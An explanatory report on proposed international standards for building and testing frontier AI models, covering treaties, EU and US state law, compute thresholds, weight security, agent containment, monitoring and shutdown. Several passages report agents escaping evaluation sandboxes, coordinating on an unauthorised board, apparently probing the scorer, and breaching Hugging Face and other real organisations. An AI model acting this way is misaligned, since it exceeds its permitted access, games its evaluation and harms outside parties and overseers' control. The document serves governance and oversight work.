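# International standards for building and testing frontier AI models: who would run them, and how they differ from developers' voluntary commitments

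## What an international standard for frontier AI is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysis, while narrow systems do only one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build frontier models. An international standard is a requirement, legally binding or not, that several governments have agreed on for building or testing these models. Governments, scientists and several developers have called for such standards. As of December 2026, none binds any developer worldwide.

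Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on a meaning for "frontier" AI in November 2023, in a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It also covers narrow systems with harmful abilities, which the usual sense of "frontier model" leaves out. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so a requirement for "frontier models" needs a way to determine which models it covers at any given date.

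### One requirement in four forms

People use "standard" for at least four different things. A requirement such as "test the model for cyberattack ability before release" would read differently in each.

| Form | How the requirement would read | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | "To measure cyberattack ability, set the model these tasks, with these tools and this many attempts, and score the results as follows." | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it |
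| Legal rule | "No developer may release a frontier model here without first testing it for cyberattack ability." | Developers within that country's legal reach |
| Treaty obligation | "Each party shall require developers under its jurisdiction to test frontier models for cyberattack ability before release." | Governments that have ratified the treaty |
| Company's promise | "We will test our models for cyberattack ability before we release them." | Nobody in law, unless some other rule makes the promise enforceable |

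A technical standard is a published specification of how to do or measure something. Without one, two developers can both report that they tested for cyberattack ability when one asked its model written questions about hacking and the other had its model attack a simulated company network for a week. A standard makes the two results comparable, but it doesn't compel anyone to follow it. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a late-2026 article in the digital identity trade publication Biometric Update, rightly argues that standards can define what evidence a system must leave behind, but governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty is.

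California and the EU already impose binding legal duties on developers of frontier models, according to the same article. By contrast, US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework. Developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but they break no law if they decline. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing.

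Treaties bind states, so one normally binds a developer only after the developer's government has turned the obligation into domestic law. Signing the treaty does not do this. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business press, explains that a signature expresses support for a treaty's aim, and that a state becomes a party when it ratifies the treaty.

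A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. Developers usually set out the details in their own safety framework, which states which risks they test for, at what level of risk they act, and what they then do. OpenAI, for instance, rates its models against "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cybersecurity. Some commitments are joint, like those that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A commitment can be stricter than any law in force, and a company can write or rewrite one in weeks.

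The forms can also be combined. A treaty could oblige governments to pass a testing law, the law could cite a technical standard for the test method, and the standard's drafters could start from what companies already do.

### The four jobs

Whatever its form, the cyberattack test comes to nothing unless somebody does four jobs.

Whoever writes a requirement about "cyberattack ability" has to define the term. It might mean finding unknown flaws in software or carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. The writer then has to decide what a developer must do when its model is found to have that ability.

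Someone has to test the model, whether the developer's own staff, a firm it hires or a government body. To produce useful results, outside testers need access to more than the public version, because that version refuses some requests and testing it reveals little about what the model could do without those refusals.

Somebody has to decide whether the developer complies, and a test score isn't enough to settle that. The assessor also has to check whether the developer tested the version it released, with the tools that customers would have. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco, a scholar at Alfaisal University, argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, and that someone should revisit the rating after updates or failed safeguards.

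Somebody also has to act on a breach, for example by fining the developer or ordering it to delay or withdraw the model. Timing matters because nobody can recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) once they leave the developer's control. A regulator that steps in after such a release can punish the developer but can't undo the release.

In a purely voluntary system, the developer may do all four jobs itself. A technical standard covers only part of one job, the writing. The US executive order gives officials access to a model, which testing would need, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the only purpose of that access is to identify which models fall under the framework. Biometric Update describes a division of labour that is now taking shape: the UN offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies turn principles into technical requirements, governments write and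 enforce the obligations, and independent evaluators check compliance. It is still undecided who would have the power to enforce across borders.

An international agreement has to cover the conduct of governments as well as developers. Suppose a country ratifies a testing treaty and then lets a favored domestic developer skip the test. The developer may have broken no domestic law, but the government has breached the treaty, and another government or body has to notice and respond.

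### Why a national rule may not be enough

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the US has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Other countries mainly use models built abroad. Their governments can still set conditions for selling those models in their territory, as the EU does, and the size of the EU's market gives developers a strong reason to comply. A small country that set similar conditions might lose access to the model.

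Conditions on sale also miss harm that happens before a system is sold. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own through software tools) had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. According to Biometric Update, the incident happened during testing, before the system reached customers, so an Australian law requiring a cyberattack test before release would not have prevented it.

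National measures can also affect people in other countries. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for 18 days for everyone, including users abroad, who had no part in the decision.

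Another concern is competition, because a government that requires two months of testing delays its own developers while foreign rivals release their models. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, since developers also want access to large markets and will accept a lot to get it. But governments do appear to reason this way. Portfolio suggests that many may be wary of international frameworks that limit their options at home when competitors are not taking on similar duties at the same pace. A shared requirement would ease that worry, at least among the countries that adopted it.

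An international standard could also spare developers some work. A company that sells in thirty countries could face thirty different cyberattack tests, and governments have not settled whether an evaluation in one jurisdiction would count in another. The standard would still almost certainly have to work through national law, because states have the courts and the police powers.

### Bletchley and the AI institutes

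On 1 November 2023, the UK brought together the EU and 28 countries, including itself, the United States and China, at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) records their agreement that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also agreed that developers bear a particular responsibility for safety, which includes testing. The resulting Bletchley Declaration is a political statement. Governments agreed that developers ought to test their models, but left open what the test should be, who should check it and what should happen to a developer that skipped it.

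The UK launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute at the same summit, and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies how to test it better. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and announced agreements on pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are voluntary. Under them, an institute can run the cyberattack test and tell the developer what it found, but it has no power to hold back the release.

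The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has linked the AI institutes or equivalent bodies of ten governments, counting the EU as one, since November 2024. AISI lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, which leaves out China, and says they aim for internationally recognised approaches to measuring advanced AI. Members changed the name from "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" at a meeting in San Diego in 2025, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network's output so far fits that focus. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announces a list of key practices and the questions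 that members have not resolved. This material could be used to write a technical standard, but it does not require anyone to test a model.

### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) is a treaty that would bind the governments that join it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties undertake to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16, which comes closest to the cyberattack example, requires each party to have measures for managing AI risks. These measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and again after significant changes.

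That duty to require testing is weak. The Convention has no category for frontier models, no list of dangerous abilities, no test method and no pass mark, and it leaves each party a wide margin in judging when testing is appropriate. Its drafters were not aiming at frontier models, and in the explanatory report published with the treaty they stress that they did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such (Council of Europe, 2024). A government could ratify the Convention, require that hiring and welfare software be tested for discrimination, never require that a frontier model be tested for cyberattack abilities, and still have a reasonable case that it had complied.

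The exemptions weaken the duty further. National defence falls outside the treaty, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, which covers most of the period in which a developer trains and tests a frontier model. This exemption does not apply if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that gets into a government's health files during a test might meet that condition, though no party has yet had reason to argue this.

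The Convention's rules are loosest for private companies, which build most frontier models. A party must address the risks from their activities, but it can do so either by applying the Convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. So a government might try to meet a binding treaty obligation by citing its developers' voluntary commitments. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is a little strong, since governments must still address the risks, but it might make little practical difference to developers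 in countries that choose other measures.

Each party must set up independent domestic oversight and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, which the parties are to resolve by negotiation or other peaceful means. Portfolio notes that the Conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. The Conference could consider additions to the treaty, and the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on frontier testing is conceivable. An amendment to the Convention itself would need every party's acceptance.

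The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty-register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the ratification requirement is met, so even four more ratifications the next day could not have brought it into force before February 2027. General treaty law already obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. China has not signed and could not have done so, because signature is open only to member states, the EU and the outside states that took part in the drafting. To join, China would need an invitation, which the Council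 of Europe can issue only once the treaty is in force.

As of December 2026, no international standard obliges a developer to test a frontier model for cyberattack ability or anything else. There are declarations, a network of institutes, a treaty waiting for ratifications and a growing number of appeals, including a call by 22 leaders in September for common standards and mandatory testing before deployment. The same month, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, but negotiations on the convention still needed a mandate. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to start negotiations.

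## Which models and developers would be covered

A standard for frontier models needs a rule for deciding which models and developers it covers. Existing laws and proposals base this on the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured abilities, or the size of the company. Each criterion covers a somewhat different group.

### The figures already in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need a little over three weeks to do that many, at the chip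 speed and utilisation used in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

California's *SB 53* (2025) sets its compute threshold at ten times the EU's. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above a set level count as "large" and must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

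| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing the line | A presumption that the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model" | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Developer's revenue | No test | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the fuller duties | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the fuller duties |
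| Capability | The Commission can designate a model below the line | Each large developer sets its own thresholds | Each large developer sets its own thresholds |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill covered models above 10^26 operations whose computation had cost more than $100 million. The amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. A cost test becomes looser as computing gets cheaper. If prices halve, a $150 million training run becomes a $75 million run and is no longer covered, although the resulting model is just as capable.

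A fixed compute figure has the opposite problem, because it covers more models each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier, so someone has to keep it current. The European Commission can amend the EU figure through secondary legislation. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider how early a developer can know that a definition covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also take account of thresholds in international standards, so an internationally agreed figure could become part of Californian law.

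### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each piece of text), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each active parameter takes part in roughly two operations to make the model's prediction and four more to calculate how to correct it.

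Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, or 10^11. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just under the EU line. With 20 trillion tokens the result is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over it. The crossing point is about 16.7 trillion tokens. Nobody would expect the two models to differ much in what they can do, but only the larger run triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

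The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An estimate for the smaller run could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, and one for the larger run from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25. Both ranges include the 10^25 threshold, so an honest developer could report either run as above or below it.

The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters because it applies to "dense" models, in which every parameter processes every token. Many large models instead send each token through only part of the network. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, using the total would overstate the compute tenfold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute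 for complex architectures and the need for standard methods. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. This works for any architecture but requires good records of how the chips were used.

### What the formula leaves out

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, usually comes after the initial training on text. The formula omits this compute if D includes only the original training text, but the laws count it. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, and the European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The addition can matter for a model close to a compute threshold. Suppose the 15-trillion-token model then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts. At two operations per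 parameter per token, that adds 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 10^25, not counting the compute for any training updates that follow.

Neither the formula nor the legal totals include the computation used to run a model after training. A developer can let a finished model work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or run many copies and pick the best answer. The model may then succeed at a cyberattack task it used to fail, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

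Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, leaves a wider gap in coverage. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. For example, a 20-billion-parameter model might learn from 5 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a model with 500 billion active parameters. Training the smaller model would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the data would take another 10^24. The total is about a sixth of the EU threshold, however much compute went into training the larger model, and the smaller model may have acquired a good part of the larger one's abilities.

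Even without distillation, developers can disagree about which compute to count. The Commission leaves out exploratory experiments whose only benefit is what staff learned from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper, recommends counting all the compute a project used, except for work done only to reduce risks to society and the compute behind existing open resources. It criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for advising developers to leave out discarded branches of training. The Forum and the Commission agree on some points. For example, the Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends treating all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, and the Commission does the same. If an international standard set a compute figure without a common counting rule, developers could choose the method that gave the smaller total.

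### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids these accounting problems. If the concern is that a model could break into a company network without human help, the standard can apply extra duties to any model that can do so, whether the ability came from a huge training run, distillation or longer computation when the model is used.

The drawback is that nobody can apply the threshold until somebody has tested the model. A developer therefore can't know before training whether the rules will cover the project. The threshold also can't govern how the developer handles the model before the first test, when the model may already have the dangerous ability.

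Another difficulty is that developers set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes such as an unsupervised cyberattack. But it leaves each large developer to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. One company could set its threshold at finding unknown software flaws and another at completing an entire intrusion, so the same model could meet the first threshold but not the second. OpenAI, for example, defines its own "High" and "Critical" levels, which competitors have no obligation to use.

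Thresholds can also be relative or absolute. The EU defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission confirms that this level will rise over time, which keeps the rules aimed at the frontier. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models are released. California's legislature made a similar point in its findings, warning that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. An absolute threshold seems better for a standard concerned with specific dangers.

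### Using compute and capability together

The compute and capability triggers fit together fairly well because they become available at different times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using compute to detect models that might be risky and deserve a closer look. Developers would have to test those models, and evaluations and risk assessments would then inform which safeguards are appropriate.

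Before training, the developer of the 20-trillion-token model would estimate that it needed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, notify the regulator and plan its tests. If the finished model reached none of the capability thresholds, the developer would mainly have to record the results and test again after major changes. If it crossed the cyberattack threshold, the developer might have to secure the weights more tightly, restrict access or delay release.

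The EU already has part of this arrangement. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can mean before training begins. It can then argue from benchmark results or forecasts that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the burden of proof is on the developer, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission holds that a model with dangerous abilities still poses a risk the developer has to manage, even if the product refuses harmful requests. That is sensible, since users sometimes get around refusals.

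A compute threshold that only triggers testing can be set fairly low, because a harmless model that crosses it goes through just one unnecessary round of tests. Those tests would still burden a small developer, though, and Biometric Update warns that broad requirements before release could also delay legitimate security research. It also describes a narrower proposal from Federico Fusco, which would apply additional duties only where a model has serious cyber capability and exposure to harm is foreseeable. This would spare more developers, but someone would still have to find out which models have the capability, and a compute threshold is the cheapest way to decide which ones to test.

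Even a low compute threshold will miss some capable small models. The EU therefore lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An international standard could give national regulators a similar power, though governments would have to agree on what evidence justifies using it.

### Covering the company instead of the model

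Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. They point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so abilities and risks no longer come from one model alone. They add that criteria based on a model's characteristics may go out of date quickly. They draw on American financial and insurance regulation, where governments supervise firms whose risky products change fast.

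This approach would settle many arguments over how to count computation. A company supervised for its frontier work would stay supervised when it distilled a small model or found a way to improve results by using more computation when a model runs. But the result depends on how the law defines a large developer. California and New York use revenue, which is easy to check and protects small firms, but it is a better guide to how much paperwork a company can bear than to whether its model needs a test. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model above 10^26 operations before selling anything. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and would not have to publish a safety framework.

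### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for months before release, and they may never release some models. Staff can still give these models access to code, computers and the internet. The incident involving Australia's Medicare portal happened during testing, as did others. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that AI systems under evaluation had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access.

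According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research and development before that point. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover it. If a developer does bring a model to market, its risk assessment must also cover the period before release, because the Commission treats the model's life as beginning with its main training run.

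California and New York apply some duties to training and internal use. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. If it is also a "large" developer, its framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer specifies in California and the regulator must agree to in New York. The public transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to third parties.

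An international standard would need to follow this second approach to cover internal models. The country where the developer operates or trains the model would have to impose the duty, because there is no product for other governments to keep out of their markets.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Releasing the weights lets outside researchers study the model and lets people adapt it without the developer's permission. After that, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or force anyone to install a safer version.

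Existing laws cover open-weight frontier models. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, which fits a release of weights.

People who modify the model afterwards are harder to cover. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model, that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, which might be more than enough to remove its refusals, would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the state's earlier, unsuccessful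 bill, describes a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would also have missed such a change. Lowering these thresholds would bring in thousands of harmless modifications and still not stop someone who ignored the law.

So most of the standard's requirements have to apply to the original developer before publication. Whether a model crosses a capability threshold should depend on what it can do once others have removed its safeguards. Fusco prefers to handle a dangerous model by giving different users different levels of access, which is impossible after an open release. A regulator can also designate a model too late, for instance if a small distilled model falls below the compute threshold and the regulator discovers its abilities a month after publication.

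## What developers would have to do while building a model

Proposals for standards increasingly cover a model's development as well as its release, because a rule that applies only at release cannot govern training and testing before then. One detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act. Another is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes the practices and controls that the institute thinks developers most urgently need.

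### Why attention moved from release to development

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government (2023) was already encouraging companies to publish their safety policies, and it described both safe development and safe deployment as part of their role. But according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the frameworks that companies then wrote dealt mainly with deploying finished models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports his view that faster progress now calls for tools for safe development and evaluation.

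A model can escape during testing, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also lists misuse by staff and theft as dangers before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cyber evaluation, a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the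 agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If that is right, trying to do well on a test was enough to lead the agents to attack an outside company.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

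Government testers have had the same problem. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in one of the institute's own cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. A containment standard that applied only to companies would not cover the institute, even though it runs the same dangerous tests.

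### What the Code and AISI's document ask for

The EU Code and AISI's October document agree that risk management has to start well before release. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. AISI says progress has outpaced several existing practices, especially because risks now emerge during development. Both also accept that the methods are unfinished. The Code calls finding the most effective ones "an evolving challenge", and AISI wants to work out best practice with developers before anyone turns it into formal technical standards.

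Only the Code sets deadlines and requires developers to send documents to a named authority, the EU's AI Office. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort. Under the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, so a practice AISI first recommended could help a developer comply with the Code if it became part of such a standard.

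On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published more detailed advice on containing agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes their ten voluntary practices. NIST's centre for testing AI, formerly CAISI, was renamed CAISSI after an executive order told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

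### Risk assessment before training

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer writes a safety framework that divides each serious risk into tiers. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might cover models that help a skilled attacker work faster, and a higher tier might cover models that complete an intrusion alone. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The framework also states who inside the company is responsible for each risk and whether governments have any say in the decision to proceed.

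Developers must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. After putting a model on the market, developers must review the framework at least every 12 months, and the review must cover any instances in which they failed to follow it.

But under the Code, a new signatory can start training before it finishes this. It has two weeks to notify the Commission about a model, then four more weeks to confirm its framework, and training can begin during those six weeks. The full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market.

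In between, the developer runs lighter tests at "trigger points" it chooses. It can tie these to time, training compute, a stage of development or the tools a model may use. For the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example, one developer might test after every 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for four tests in total. Another might test once, halfway through, and argue that this was appropriate. The Code requires both developers to justify their choices, but it sets no minimum that an inspector could check those choices against.

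The US practices come closer to a real check before training. They call for developers to do a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. An inspector could ask for the assessment and the leaders' sign-off. It would be much harder to check whether the leaders should have been satisfied, because the practices let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

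### Security of the weights and the training environment

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Developers therefore limit who can access the weights, protect the buildings and machines that hold them, and watch for misuse by their own staff. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code covers cyber, physical and insider threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* also recommends compromise assessments, in which reviewers look for signs that an intruder has broken in.

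This work can produce access logs, lists of people allowed to copy the weights, and reports from security reviews. These records show whether a developer followed its own rules, but not whether the rules were strong enough. The Code calls for an "adequate" level of protection. Under that wording, one company might let 20 engineers copy a model's weights and require a second person to approve each copy, while another gives 200 engineers unrestricted access. A checkable standard would have to specify which attackers the developer must be able to keep out, and require someone to test this by trying to break in.

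Security upgrades can also come too late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers commit to stronger security as a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. If a model passes that level between two tests, its weights remain under the weaker protection until the next test. A developer could avoid this by using the forecasts the Code already requires to estimate how much security the finished model will need, and securing the weights at that level from the start.

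### Containment and monitoring of agents

Developers contain agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes limits on the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI says it now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models.

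The US practices are less absolute. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise giving agents access only to the systems they need and routing any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved destinations. They also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

A strict sandbox can make a test less informative. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and without it the test might understate what the model could do. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. A standard would have to specify whether testers may ever use an open connection to make a test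 more realistic, or must build a convincing imitation of the internet instead.

Monitoring is meant to catch actions that get past the sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents decide whether to call a human. When OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents involved escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

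That result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already knew about. An event in September is better evidence. A model in training used a network configuration error to reach the live internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The sandbox had failed again, but staff could investigate during the run.

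The natural record to keep is a complete transcript of what each agent did. OpenAI suggested in September that developers store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also proposed hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training. If graders reward or punish the reasoning, the model may learn to leave its real plans out, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss them.

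OpenAI also recommends monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches most of the dangerous actions, but nobody could check whether a developer met that requirement without a target figure and a set of test cases. A developer can catch more by flagging almost everything, but this produces so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. An outside team could measure both the catch rate and the false alarm rate by planting known bad behaviour in the transcripts. AISI has already begun to probe frontier companies' internal monitors, so outside checks of this kind are at least feasible.

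### Limits on internal use

Internal use begins when employees give a model practical work, such as writing the company's software. OpenAI treats this as a separate stage between research and public release. A model needs a safety review before it enters this stage, and the company says it monitors all internal use in which models have tools.

Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the EU Code, like the California and New York laws, addresses risks from developers' internal use of their models. A developer could document this use by recording who may use the model, which systems it can change and which review approved that access. The UK has no equivalent legal requirement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the country's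 arrangements.

Testing a model is hard to separate from using it. When researchers ask an unfinished model to improve the code that will train its successor, they are both testing its programming ability and using its work. If a standard applied stricter limits only to "internal deployment", a developer could call this an experiment and leave the model with broad access. A rule based on access would be easier to check. It would require a review for any model that can change code outside its sandbox, whatever the researchers call the activity.

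### A means of stopping a run

Somebody has to be able to halt a training run or test as soon as agents exceed its limits. The US practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with. Covering monitor failures is sensible because a developer that can't see what hundreds of agents are doing has little basis for letting them continue. OpenAI has proposed alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm.

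The agencies advise developers who stop a training run to preserve the weights and the training environment as far as an investigation needs them. Before restarting, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. An inspector could then see when the alert came, who stopped the run, how long that took and what staff checked before resuming.

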